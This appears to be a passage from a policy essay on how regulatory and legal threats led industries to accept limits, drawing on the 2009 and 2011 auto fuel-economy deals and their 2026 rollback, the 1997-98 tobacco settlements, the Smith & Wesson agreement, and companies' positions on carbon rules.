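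All three proposed to begin the same way, with the government announcing that it intended to write the rules, the companies pausing their lawsuits, and EPA deciding on the waiver. The companies would drop the suits only once the government had finalised the decisions it owed them. The California Air Resources Board (2009), the state's air regulator, made its commitments on the understanding that EPA would finish reconsidering the waiver. For model years 2009 to 2011, before the federal rule began, it also let companies prove compliance with data from the federal fuel economy tests. EPA granted the waiver in July 2009 and issued its limits in May 2010.

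The limit was less demanding than its headline figure of 35.5 mpg made it appear, for two reasons. First, Congress had already required 35 mpg by 2020, so the deal mainly brought an existing obligation forward by four years. An official estimated that it would add $600 to the cost of a vehicle, on top of $700 from rules already in place (Schoof 2009, *California agrees to new, tougher national emissions standards*). Second, 35.5 mpg was a forecast. *President Forges Common Ground with Diverse Regional Interests on Climate Security*, published by the environmental group EDF, reports that the figure combined 39 mpg for cars with 30 for light trucks. By the formula above, the average is 35.5 only if about two-thirds of the vehicles sold are cars. If half were trucks, an industry that met both limits would average 33.9.

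The deal also bound only its signers. The manufacturers had promised not to contest the waiver, but the National Automobile Dealers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2009), the country's main business lobby, challenged it in court.

### Why the companies signed

At the time, John Campbell, a Republican congressman from California, said the companies had fought the limits "tooth and nail" six months earlier and signed only because the government now owned them. Arnold Schwarzenegger, California's governor and a supporter of the deal, also thought the rescue money had given Obama leverage. That may well be true of GM and Chrysler, but it can't explain Ford, which had not taken rescue loans, or BMW, Honda and Toyota.

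A post from NRDC (2009), by a campaigner who had fought the industry over California's law for seven years, gives most weight to the companies' own engineers, who concluded, once asked, that California's limits were achievable. By the campaigner's analysis, the business plans that Ford and GM gave Congress in December 2008 already complied with a national version of those limits. But the campaigner had long argued that the limits were affordable, and Ford's telephone call five months later suggests otherwise. Ford may have been bargaining, or its forecasts may have worsened with the economy.

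The fear of conflicting rules explains more of the companies' behaviour. Tankersley lists it among the causes of the deal, along with the industry's financial collapse and the president's popularity. By this account, executives thought they could no longer put off action and preferred one strict national rule to a patchwork. Dave McCurdy, the president of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, said that a single standard would end conflicting state rules and give carmakers certainty for long-term planning. Even companies that disliked the level of the standard had a reason to want a uniform rule, and the government could offer one because California agreed to stand aside.

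California, however, agreed to defer for five model years, and its officials had insisted on keeping the option of setting their own limits afterwards. Pre-emption, by contrast, would have ended the state's authority until Congress acted again. The companies received uniform rules for a fixed period and would then have to bargain for them again.

### The second agreement

In May 2010, the same month the first federal rules appeared, carmakers sent a new round of letters backing standards for 2017 to 2025. Chrysler, Ford, GM, Honda, Toyota and Volkswagen appear in EPA's *2010 Commitment Letters for MY2017-2025 Light-Duty and MY 2014-2018 Heavy-Duty Programs*. In July 2011 thirteen companies accepted the equivalent of 54.5 mpg by 2025, and the California Air Resources Board (2011) again backed a national programme.

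This was a much larger commitment than the first. The industry could not yet rely on electric cars to meet it, because Tesla had only recently become a serious competitor and most established carmakers had not launched an electric model. Their fleets gave them little reason to want such a limit, so political pressure better explains their support.

The later years of the agreement were less legally secure. NHTSA may set standards for only five years at a time, so in 2012 it issued binding standards for 2017 to 2021 and provisional ones for 2022 to 2025. EPA's greenhouse gas limits ran through 2025, but a new administration could revise them.

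### What happened when the threat weakened

The Detroit companies welcomed Donald Trump's plan to relax the 2025 target, which some of them were struggling to meet on schedule. In August 2018 his administration went further, proposing to freeze the standards at their 2020 level until 2026 and to withdraw California's waiver. California was prepared to fight this in court, and the companies again faced the risk of a divided market, a risk the 2009 deal had removed.

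The industry split over what to do. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, which together had about 30% of the American market, agreed with California to tighten their standards by an average of 3.7% a year from 2022 to 2026, or about 20% over the five years. They could meet one percentage point of the annual improvement with credits for electric vehicles. This was a compromise, since the Obama-era rules had required about 5% a year, or about 28% over five years. The federal rule that followed in March 2020 required 1.5% a year, or about 8% over five years.

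In September 2019 the administration declared that the 1975 law pre-empted California's greenhouse gas limits, and GM, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota, Nissan and Hyundai joined the litigation to defend that decision. They wanted one national programme, but the White House had also put pressure on them, and they feared trade measures that would hit imported vehicles and parts.

Fleet fuel economy is a rough test of which companies were following their own interests. The comparison below uses EPA's 2021 figures, which cover fleets from about that time.

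| Company | Fuel economy of its fleet | Side taken in 2019 | Do fleet and position match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | One of the two lowest | Federal | Yes |
| GM | One of the two lowest | Federal, until November 2020 | Yes, until it switched |
| Ford | Above GM and Chrysler, below its three allies | California | Unclear |
| Honda | Among the highest | California | Yes |
| BMW, Volkswagen | High | California | Yes |
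| Hyundai, Nissan | The highest | Federal | No |

Companies with efficient fleets had spent money that a strict rule would reward, while those with inefficient fleets had more to gain from a weak rule. This explains the positions of five of the eight companies in the table. Toyota, which is not in the table, is hard to place because it led the market in hybrids but also sold many large vehicles. Hyundai and Nissan are the most informative exceptions. Their fleets could most easily have met a strict standard, yet they defended a lax one, most likely because they imported vehicles and the president could punish them for it. Regulatory threats usually push companies towards a limit, but here the federal government used a threat to push them away from one.

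GM's reversal is the strongest evidence that politics mattered more than engineering. According to the Climate Litigation Database, GM announced on 23 November 2020 that it was withdrawing from the case. Trump had lost the presidential election that month, and GM said it would work with California and the incoming administration. Its plans for electric cars may have contributed, but it already had such plans in 2019, when it sided against California. The average fuel economy of its fleet could not have changed much in a year.

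### The rules in late 2026

The 2009 bargain depended on federal standards, fines for missing them, EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases, and California's waiver. By the end of 2026 the federal government had weakened or attacked all four.

Congress cut the fines for missing fuel-economy standards to zero in 2025. In September 2026 NHTSA finished rewriting the standards, and the new rule took effect on 30 November. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) reports that NHTSA expects an average of 34.9 mpg in 2031 under the new rule, compared with 49.3 under the Biden administration's 2024 rule. NPR and Reuters give 50.4 for the older target. The new rule also stops companies from trading credits earned from model year 2028 onwards, which will hurt those that sell surplus credits to less efficient rivals.

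NHTSA argues in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) that earlier standards had pushed manufacturers into designs that matched neither market demand nor the needs of American families. The Department of Transportation estimates that the rule saves manufacturers $1,289 per vehicle and costs drivers more than $1,600 in fuel over the vehicle's life. Common Dreams' *Trump Administration Sued Over 'Callous Giveaway to Big Oil and Big Auto'*, citing NHTSA's analysis, puts the average for the 2024 fleet at 35.4 mpg. If that figure is comparable with the rule's 2031 requirement, the industry as a whole met the requirement seven years early, and the rule restrains almost nobody. The two may not be comparable, because NHTSA left electric vehicles out when it set the requirement.

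EPA has also repealed its own limits. Their legal basis was its 2009 "endangerment finding", a formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health. The second Trump administration withdrew the finding and all federal climate standards for vehicles. Environmental groups, Democratic-led states and a group of young plaintiffs challenged the repeal, and the young plaintiffs asked the court to suspend it while the case continued, which would have revived the old limits. The industry's main trade group, now called the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned of "disastrous consequences" and said its members might have to restrict sales of petrol vehicles to comply (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). The court refused the suspension on 5 October but has yet to rule on the repeal itself (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of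 GHG Endangerment Finding*).

California's waiver has only partly survived so far. In 2025 Congress revoked California's permission to enforce its newest rules on car sales, as the alliance had urged. In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four older waivers, the earliest from 2009, under a law that lets Congress strike down agency rules. EPA had always treated waivers as orders, which that law does not cover. California sued, and on 2 September it won a temporary order against the move (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). The court also told EPA to restore the waivers' former status. In late October the government asked an appeals court to let the waivers go to Congress (Goldberg, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*, 2026).

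On 2 November the alliance also went to court to defend the new fuel economy rule against California, New York and two dozen other states, cities and counties. Its members include GM and Toyota, as well as Ford and Volkswagen, which had signed with California in 2019. Shepardson (2026), in *Automakers back Trump administration’s rollback of US fuel economy rules*, quotes its argument that carmakers "require certainty and stability in the standards". The rule was barely a month old, but the alliance told the court that setting it aside would endanger the planning of hundreds of new models. McCurdy had given nearly the same reason for accepting a stricter rule in 2009, so a company's request for certainty does not show how much restraint it wants.

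The brief may not reflect what Ford or Volkswagen wants, and the companies' interests had also changed. According to NPR, carmakers could in practice meet the 2024 standards only by selling electric vehicles to offset their less efficient models. Washington had since ended the tax credit for electric car buyers, which made the same standards harder to meet. Even so, the contrast with refrigerants is considerable, because makers of HFC alternatives protested when EPA relaxed their limits, while the carmakers' main association defended the relaxation of theirs.

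### What a regulatory threat can secure

The threat of stricter rules led to a binding national limit within about three years of the Supreme Court's decision, after the industry had mostly resisted them successfully for decades. The carmakers also kept their promise not to sue over the 2012–2016 rules, and they had to design vehicles to meet them.

The deal could not commit the companies to anything beyond the model years they had signed for. The political pressure that produced it weakened with the 2016 election, and the Detroit companies were soon asking for relief. The usual remedy is a law instead of a negotiated rule, but the fuel economy law has given only partial protection. Congress removed the fines for missing the standards but kept the duty to meet them, and NHTSA reinterpreted the requirement to set standards at the "maximum feasible" level. The states are now asking a court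 to decide whether NHTSA was entitled to do so.

California's separate authority was more durable, because a presidential election could not remove it directly. It gave four companies a reason to accept standards that tightened by 3.7% a year in 2019, when the federal government was proposing much weaker ones. If the industry had obtained permanent pre-emption of state rules in 2009 in return for 35.5 mpg, the Trump administration could have relaxed the national rule in 2020 with no state able to set a stricter one, and those four companies would have had no one to settle with. States that give up their power in exchange for a national limit also give up the threat that made companies accept it, while the federal government can still revise the limit.

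A single standard is cheaper to meet, and carmakers can reasonably object to rules written by officials who answer only to one state's voters. The 2009 bargain met that objection for five years without abolishing the states' power. The drawback for the companies was having to negotiate again when the term ended, and California faced the risk that either side could then ask for different terms. The dispute over state AI laws involves the same tradeoff between uniform rules and state power.

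## Legal liability: the tobacco settlements of 1997 and 1998

States had less power to regulate cigarettes than California had to regulate car emissions. Federal law let California set its own emission limits, which put pressure on carmakers, but Congress had barred states from adding to the warnings on cigarette packs, and in the 1990s many of them sued the manufacturers instead. In June 1997 the four largest cigarette companies accepted advertising limits, federal regulation and large annual payments in exchange for protection from most litigation. A year later they campaigned against a Senate bill that kept the limits, raised the payments and removed most of the protection.

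### Why smokers lost for forty years

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. Early plaintiffs argued that the companies had failed to warn them or had sold a defective product. According to Justia's *Tobacco Lawsuits Alleging Product Defects*, the companies replied that the link between smoking and cancer was too indirect to prove what had caused a particular person's illness. They also argued that smokers had accepted the danger by choosing to smoke, a defence called assumption of risk. The warning labels that Congress required from 1965 strengthened this defence, because a smoker who had seen a warning on every pack could hardly claim not to know the danger. When a second wave of suits began in the 1980s, the companies also argued that federal law pre-empted some state-law claims.

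The tobacco companies also made suing them as expensive as possible. Bulow and Klemperer (1998) explain in *The Tobacco Deal* that the companies never settled and would spend millions to win a single case, which discouraged the next plaintiff. For example, if a claim costs $1 million to settle and $5 million to fight, fighting saves money overall once it deters more than four similar claims. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, only an extremely small percentage of people whose health was affected by tobacco ever sued. Levy (1997), a critic of the states' later suits, wrote that the companies had not paid smokers a dollar in damages in forty years.

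### How the states' suits differed

Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, filed the first state suit in May 1994. ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* recounts that his lawyers sought to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers, mainly through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not easily argue that it had accepted the risk of smoking.

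Moore and his partner Richard Scruggs, a private trial lawyer, also avoided a jury by filing in a chancery court, where a judge decides alone. *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco* (Derthick, 2001) reports that they did so because a poll Scruggs commissioned in four Mississippi counties found that jurors would probably side with the companies. In the spring of 1997 the judge ruled that the companies could not subtract the state's cigarette tax revenue, or its savings when smokers died early, from its medical costs.

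Florida's legislature went further in 1994 with a statute that removed the assumption-of-risk defence when the state sued for Medicaid costs. The statute also let the state prove its case with statistics, without linking each patient's illness to smoking, and let courts divide the damages by market share. Derthick notes that the legislature passed it without debate, by adding it to an obscure bill in the last week of the session.

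Suing cost the states little, because private lawyers generally paid for the cases in return for a share of any winnings. By the end of May 1997, 31 states had followed Mississippi in suing.

Evidence from inside the industry made all of these suits more dangerous to the companies. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, stole about 4,000 pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, the third-largest company, and gave them to Scruggs in exchange for a job and gifts, including the money for a house. Stanton Glantz, a California professor, posted the documents on the internet in July 1995. They indicated that the companies had hidden what they knew about the health effects of smoking, which weakened the argument that the warning label was enough to inform smokers.

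The first company to settle was Liggett, which had less than 2% of the market and was close to bankruptcy. In March 1996 it agreed to pay each of five states $1 million over ten years plus a share of its profits, though it had no profits at the time. In return for these light terms, Liggett handed over secret industry documents and admitted the dangers of smoking. The other companies had depended on nobody settling, but Liggett had little to lose and so had the least reason to keep to that strategy.

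### What the lawsuits did to the companies' value

During 1997 the number of suits by governments and unions against Philip Morris, the largest company, rose from 25 to 105. Individual suits against it doubled to 375. No jury had yet decided a state's case, but investors had already lowered their valuations of the companies.

Bulow and Klemperer worked out the effect for RJR, the second-largest company, at the end of March 1997. Its shares and debt, excluding the debt of the food company Nabisco, were worth $15.4 billion, including $8.7 billion for its stake in Nabisco and about $5.7 billion for its foreign cigarette business. That left about $1 billion for an American cigarette business that earned $1.5 billion in operating profit that year. RJR's chief executive, Steven Goldstone, complained that investors gave the business "zero value".

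A company in this position has a lot to gain even from an expensive settlement. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that the June 1997 deal would have cost the companies perhaps 40% of what their American businesses would have been worth without lawsuits. Investors had already discounted RJR's American business by far more than that.

The companies faced other pressures besides lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, the public had come to despise the industry, and both Philip Morris and RJR had new leaders by the time talks began in April 1997. But the companies asked above all for legal protection, which suggests that liability mattered most.

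### The resolution of June 1997

The companies, most of the state attorneys general and the lawyers for several large class actions announced the "tobacco resolution" on 20 June 1997. Under its terms, cigarettes could contain no more than 12 milligrams of tar, and the FDA would regulate them. The resolution also banned outdoor advertising, sports sponsorship in a brand's name, branded clothing, and human or cartoon figures in advertisements and on packs. Most of the remaining advertising would have to be black text on a white background.

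The companies would also pay the government $10 billion at once and then 35 cents per pack, rising to 62 cents after five years. If youth smoking did not fall by 35% within ten years, they would owe up to about 8 cents more per pack.

In return, the resolution would have ended the states' suits and all class actions, and ruled out punitive damages for past conduct. Individual smokers could still sue, and courts could award up to $5 billion a year in total. The companies would pay 20% of that, at most $1 billion a year, and the government would cover the rest from the new payments. Bulow and Klemperer point out that this would have ended the strategy of fighting every case, because settling a claim for $1 million would cost a company $200,000, less than spending $250,000 to win in court.

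The advertising limits were probably less of a sacrifice than they looked. The companies' negotiators gave up the Marlboro Man and Joe Camel, a cartoon mascot, after the first day of talks. Bulow and Klemperer argue that because new smokers tend to stay loyal to a brand, companies compete so hard for them that they spend most of the future profit in winning them. A ban that applies to every company saves that money. Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that British cigarette companies objected strongly to similar limits. Managers whose careers depended on marketing also had reasons to object, as did companies that relied on advertising to justify a premium price.

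### Who would have paid

The annual payments were affordable because the companies could expect to pass them through to smokers. The FTC's *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1997), by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, found that cigarette companies had in the past recovered the full amount of tax increases by raising prices. Smokers cut back only a little when prices rise, because nicotine is addictive. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price, and most estimates for cigarettes were around −0.4:

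*fall in sales (%) = 0.4 × rise in price (%)*

In 1997 the companies sold about 23.9 billion packs at an average retail price of $1.90, and made an operating profit of 33 cents on each. If they passed on the first payment of 35 cents a pack in full, the price would rise by 18.4% and sales would fall by about 7.4%, or 1.8 billion packs. The government would collect 35 cents on each of the remaining 22.1 billion packs, about $7.7 billion a year. The companies would lose the 33-cent profit on each of the 1.8 billion packs they no longer sold, about $0.6 billion.

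The result depends heavily on how much of the payment the companies can pass on:

| Share of the 35 cents passed on | Rise in retail price | Fall in sales | Raised per year | Change in companies' yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28 cents | 5.9% | $7.9 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 100% | 35 cents | 7.4% | $7.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 110% | 38.5 cents | 8.1% | $7.7 billion | +$0.1 billion |

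If the companies absorb even a fifth of the payment, their loss more than triples, because they lose 7 cents on every pack they still sell. If they raise prices by slightly more than the payment, their profits rise. A single company could not safely raise its prices this way because its rivals would undercut it, but a payment that falls on every company gives them all a reason to raise prices together.

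Using rounder figures, Bulow and Klemperer estimate that the full rate of 62 cents would reduce sales by about 12%. The companies would lose about $1 billion a year, and the government would collect about $13 billion. They call the deal a "win-win" for everyone who negotiated it and conclude that only consumers, on whose behalf lawyers had filed the class actions, would lose. Public health officials could reply that the policy was meant to raise the price so that some people would smoke less or never start.

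FTC staff similarly estimated that the companies could obtain the legal protections by giving up as little as $15 billion in after-tax profit over 25 years, or $10 billion in present value. A later FTC evaluation put the loss at about 17% of the present value of their profits. The industry objected that the staff had underestimated the price increase and overestimated the profits, and predicted that a pack would cost $1.52 more by 2007. The staff answered that this figure included general inflation. Without inflation, the industry's forecast was an increase of 67 to 79 cents, close to the staff's forecast of 72 cents.

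The staff worried more about a clause that exempted the companies from antitrust law, because it might let them discuss prices with each other. In one of their scenarios, closer coordination would bring the companies another $123 billion in after-tax profit over 25 years, which the staff described as possible but uncertain.

### The McCain bill

The resolution needed an act of Congress, because the private parties could not limit future lawsuits, exempt themselves from antitrust law or bind companies that had not signed. Most public health groups and the leaders of Congress had taken no part in the talks, and Bulow and Klemperer call their absence a major tactical blunder.

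The Senate Commerce Committee, under John McCain, approved a bill in April 1998 that began from the resolution but soon moved away from it. C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, led the activists who pressed for harsher terms. The bill raised the payment to about $1.10 a pack and the youth-smoking penalty to as much as 28 cents. It did not protect the companies from class actions or punitive damages. An early draft limited plaintiffs' claims to the companies' American tobacco assets, which Bulow and Klemperer think would have been enough to make the deal worthwhile for shareholders. After the Senate's amendments, the bill contained almost no legal protection.

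The form of the payment also hurt the companies. The resolution set a charge per pack, whereas the bill fixed a total for the industry, $14.4 billion in the first year and $23.6 billion in the fifth, and divided it by market share. If a company with a quarter of the market sold one more pack without taking the sale from a rival, it would owe $1.10 on that pack, but because the industry's total is fixed, the charges on all the other packs would fall by a combined $1.10. The company would save a quarter of that, 27.5 cents, so the extra pack would cost it only 82.5 cents. In a standard model of four competing companies, the price therefore rises by 82.5 cents instead of $1.10. The companies would absorb the remaining 27.5 cents out of a profit of 33 cents a pack.

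In April the companies began a well-financed advertising campaign that attacked the bill as a huge tax increase. On 17 June 1998 the bill's supporters failed to win enough votes to end debate, and it died.

The Senate raised the amount the companies would have to pay at the same time as it removed their legal protection, so the sequence of events does not show which change mattered more to them. They might have fought a bill that cost them most of their profit even if it had given them full immunity. But they had accepted federal regulation and most of the advertising limits a year earlier, so those terms cannot explain why they turned against the bill.

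### The agreement of November 1998

The threat from the courts also weakened that summer. A judge in Indiana dismissed the state's suit in July, and another dismissed Idaho's in September. Washington had lost its claim for Medicaid costs. In August a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes. When the companies and attorneys general resumed private talks, most of the 46 states that had not yet settled either had weak cases or had never sued.

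They signed a more modest agreement on 23 November 1998. (Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately.)

| | Resolution, June 1997 | McCain bill, June 1998 | Agreement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per pack | 35 cents, rising to 62 | About $1.10 | About 35 cents in the long run |
| FDA regulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marketing limits | Broad | Broad | Narrower, including bans on billboards and cartoons |
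| Penalty if youth smoking stays high | Up to about 8 cents a pack | Up to about 28 cents a pack, plus charges on individual companies | None |
| Protection from lawsuits | State suits, class actions, punitive damages for past conduct | Almost none | State suits only |
| Companies' position | Agreed | Campaigned against it | Agreed |

The companies accepted weaker limits in the 1998 deal than in the 1997 one because it offered them less legal protection. Congress did not give the FDA power over tobacco until 2009, in a law that drew on the language of the McCain bill and that Philip Morris by then supported.

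The companies' consent also gave the states advertising limits that might not have survived as legislation. The US Constitution protects commercial speech, so the companies could have challenged many of the limits in court if Congress had imposed them. By signing the settlement, they agreed not to contest its constitutionality.

The agreement's critics objected that lawyers and officials had written national policy in private. The payments depended on national sales, so smokers would pay the higher price even if their state didn't sign. Snyder (2007) reports that Oklahoma would have received nothing if it had refused, while its residents would still have paid about $4 more per ten-pack carton. States outside the negotiations had a week to decide whether to sign. Six of the signatories, including the tobacco states of North Carolina, Kentucky and Virginia, had never sued.

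### Payments from companies that did not sign

The agreement would have collapsed if new companies could have sold cigarettes without making the payments. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that a pack cost about 20 cents to make and that the payments, including those to the four states that had settled earlier, came to about 40 cents a pack. A company that stayed out of the agreement could therefore have easily undercut the large companies.

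The states agreed to pass a law requiring companies outside the agreement to put a similar amount per pack into escrow, an account held against possible future claims. The official reason was that these companies might also harm smokers one day, and the states would need money to collect. But the deposits were not tax-deductible, so a company had to raise its price by about 55 cents to cover a 35-cent deposit, which left it about 20 cents worse off than a company that had signed. FTC staff had already said that companies would probably treat the deposits as lost under a similar clause in the 1997 resolution, which held the money for 35 years. A state that did not pass the law risked losing its entire share of the settlement money.

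Small companies that signed received a subsidy instead. They owed the states nothing on sales up to 125% of their 1997 level, even though the price of cigarettes was about to rise. Liggett had a separate legal argument for exemption from escrow, so Philip Morris paid it $150 million to sign and another $150 million for three brands that were probably worth half as much.

Because of these terms, critics say the settlement protected the companies it was supposed to punish. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a cartel and notes that four companies still held 96% of the market a few years later, even though starting a cigarette company takes little capital. But the barrier was not complete, since companies outside the agreement had increased their share from about 1% to nearly 4%. Some barrier was also justified, because without one smokers could have switched to untaxed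 cigarettes, which would have undone the price increase and deprived the states of their money. The rule that kept competitors out also kept the limits in force, and the companies would not have signed without it.

### Prices, profits and smoking afterwards

The settlement raised cigarette prices by more than it cost the companies. According to Snyder, Jeremy Bulow later estimated that the companies had raised prices by about $2 a carton beyond their taxes and settlement payments, which was about what the cigarettes cost to make. The Cato Institute reported higher sales, larger profits and higher share prices at the biggest companies. Both are critics of the settlement, but their account agrees with what FTC staff had warned could happen if the companies coordinated their prices more closely.

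Snyder estimates that the settlement directly reduced smoking by about 4%. In the worked example, a 35-cent price increase cut sales by 7%, and the actual increase was larger. Either smokers were less sensitive to price than the usual estimates implied, or the 4% figure leaves out some of the effect.

The states received the money, but many did not spend it on preventing smoking. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services reports that observers saw the lack of sustained funding for state tobacco control programmes as the settlement's greatest disappointment. The failed bill would have set aside $2.5 billion a year for this purpose.

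### Smith & Wesson and the gunmakers

American cities tried the same approach on gunmakers. From late 1998 about thirty cities and counties sued the industry, many to recover the cost of policing and medical care after shootings. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest handgun manufacturers, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several of the local governments. The company promised to fit locks to its handguns, to develop guns that only their owner could fire, and to stop supplying dealers who did not follow a code of conduct. The code barred them, for instance, from selling at gun shows unless every sale there involved a background check. In return, the governments that signed agreed to drop their suits or not to file new ones.

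No other large manufacturer followed. The National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, condemned the agreement as a surrender, and many gun owners and dealers boycotted the company. Its sales fell sharply. In 2001 its British owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million, having bought it for about $112 million in 1987. The George W. Bush administration did not enforce the agreement.

The rest of the industry asked legislators for protection from lawsuits. Most states passed laws against such suits, and in October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act bars most suits against gunmakers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products, and it required courts to dismiss the cases already under way. Its exceptions include suits over defective guns and suits against companies that knowingly break laws on gun sales. Congress also required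 dealers to supply a lock or other storage device with each handgun, the only part of the Smith & Wesson agreement that became a general rule. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on the act to reject a suit by Mexico against Smith & Wesson and other companies.

### When lawsuits lead to limits

Both industries asked Congress for immunity. The gunmakers got it with almost no concessions because they had a friendly majority and millions of customers who would vote to defend them. The cigarette companies had neither, so they offered limits in exchange. In the rule for when a company gives in, liability cut the company's profit without a limit from 100 to 80. If a legislature restores the 100, the company has no reason to accept a limit that leaves it with 70. Lawsuits therefore produce restraint only where lawmakers refuse to grant unconditional protection, and an industry facing serious claims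 will usually try the lawmakers first.

Smith & Wesson's agreement also shows how settling alone can hurt a company. A gun buyer who disliked the agreement could choose another brand the same day, so the company bore the cost of the limits and could not recover it through higher prices. By contrast, only about 10% of smokers changed brands in a given year, and the tobacco settlement covered almost every rival. Liggett did gain by settling alone, but it gave the states evidence against its competitors and accepted few limits on its own sales.

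The claims have to threaten the company without bankrupting it. Goldstone argued that if lawsuits bankrupted RJR, a reorganised industry could keep selling the same cigarettes without the old liabilities. Bulow and Klemperer agree that new owners of the brands would have much less reason to trade marketing limits for legal protection. The negotiators also divided the initial damages under the McCain bill according to what each company had to lose, measured by its stock market value. Philip Morris would have owed 68% of these damages, though it had sold 23% of the cigarettes smoked since 1950, while RJR would have owed 7%, though it had sold 31%.

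Finally, the plaintiffs must want limits and be able to offer an end to lawsuits in return. The attorneys general could settle for their states but could not stop private suits without Congress, so their 1998 agreement was worth less to the companies and contained fewer limits than the 1997 proposal. Smokers who sue for damages usually do not negotiate limits. In 1999, a Florida jury in a class action found that the companies had conspired to conceal the dangers of smoking. The state's supreme court later broke up the class but let its former members rely on the jury's findings in their own cases, and about 8,000 of them sued. Between 2009 and 2013 they won 71 of 105 trials, after decades in which smokers had almost never won. The verdicts required the companies to pay damages but did not limit how they made or sold cigarettes.

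## An advantage over rivals: power and oil companies on carbon limits

The escrow rules of 1998 protected the large cigarette companies from cheaper rivals. Some companies go further and want a rule mainly because it raises their rivals' costs, even though it raises their own too. American power and oil companies are an example. Between 2005 and 2020 Congress and EPA tried several times to limit carbon dioxide, and companies in the same business took opposite sides.

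### How a costly rule can raise profits

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity company, discovered such an advantage by accident. In 2004 it opposed a ballot measure that required utilities to get part of their power from renewable sources, but voters passed it. Kennard (2020) recounts in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that the rule burdened Xcel's biggest competitors, older natural gas plants, far more than Xcel. The plants' owners had paid off the construction costs and could normally offer low prices. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard.

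Kennard explains such reversals with a model of two companies that sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. A rule of strictness r adds r/F to the cost of every unit, where F measures how cheaply a company can comply. A high F may reflect newer equipment, a contract for clean electricity or a location far from coal country. With no other production costs, company i's profit is

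*profit of i = (α + rγ)² ÷ 9, where γ = 1/Fj − 2/Fi*

α is the size of the market and Fj is the rival's value of F. A stricter rule raises company i's profit only if γ is positive, which requires Fi to be more than twice Fj.

In a market of size α = 10 with no rule, each company earns 100/9, or 11.1. If the government imposes a rule of strictness 1, and company i has an F of 5 while its rival has an F of 1, the rule adds 0.2 to company i's cost per unit and 1 to its rival's. Company i's γ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so its profit rises to 10.6²/9, or 12.5. The rival's γ is 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, so its profit falls to 8.2²/9, or 7.5.

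Company i gains because the price rises by more than its costs do. In this model the price rises by a third of the two companies' combined added costs, which is (0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.4. Company i therefore receives 0.4 more per unit, while its cost per unit rises by 0.2. If its rival's added cost were less than twice its own, the price increase would not cover company i's added cost.

| Compliance advantage (Fi ÷ Fj) | Company i's profit | Rival's profit |
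|---|---|---|
| No rule | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 1 (no advantage) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

A company whose rival's compliance costs are one and a half times its own still loses from the rule, though less than the rival does. In every row the two companies together earn less than the 22.2 they earned with no rule, so a trade association that speaks for both would have reason to oppose the rule.

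The factor of two applies only to a market with two companies. Kennard also gives the condition for a larger market, in which the rule binds domestic producers but not importers:

*Fi must exceed N ÷ (M − 1) times the average F of its domestic rivals*

N is the number of companies in the market and M is the number that the rule binds. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the rivals that find compliance hardest. With ten domestic companies and no imports, an advantage of 10/9, or about 11%, is enough for a company to gain, and several can gain at once. If ten importers also sell in the market, the required advantage rises to 20/9, or about 2.2 times. Competitors outside the rule make it harder, but not impossible, for the companies it binds to profit.

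In the model, each company also offers campaign money to a policymaker, who weighs it against her own view of the right policy. When she has almost no wish to regulate, the company that would gain from regulation stops contributing, while the one that would lose keeps contributing as a precaution. Kennard compares this with the George W. Bush years, when an oil-backed group, the Global Climate Coalition, lobbied against the Kyoto climate treaty and no companies that supported the treaty put up much resistance. Less intuitively, helping the weaker company comply can lead to a laxer rule, because the stronger one then has less to gain and lobbies less.

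### Evidence from the 2009 climate bill

Kennard tests the model on the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, often called the Waxman-Markey bill. It would have created a cap-and-trade system, which set a falling national limit on greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold a tradable permit for each ton they emitted. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 26 June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate the following year.

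Investors expected the bill to cost most companies money. After the House vote, the shares of listed manufacturers did worse on average than the wider market's movements would have implied, but in many industries a minority of companies did better.

Kennard's main test was whether companies with vulnerable competitors were more likely to support the bill. She counted a company as a supporter if it both reported lobbying on the bill and endorsed it publicly. As proxies for competitors' costs, she used the share of competitors in places that relied heavily on coal-fired electricity and the share in places with coal reserves. A company one standard deviation above the mean on either measure was about 70% more likely to lobby in favour, a rise from only 0.8% to about 1.4%. A company's own location in coal country made no statistically significant difference, which fits the theory that costs relative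 to rivals matter more than absolute costs.

This evidence is suggestive, and Kennard calls the estimates purely correlational. The larger of her two samples has 2,722 companies, so if 0.8% of them lobbied in favour, the result rests on about 22 supporters. Location is also a rough guide to a company's costs, because a firm may produce in several places. The result did hold up in several checks, including one for industries that would receive free permits.

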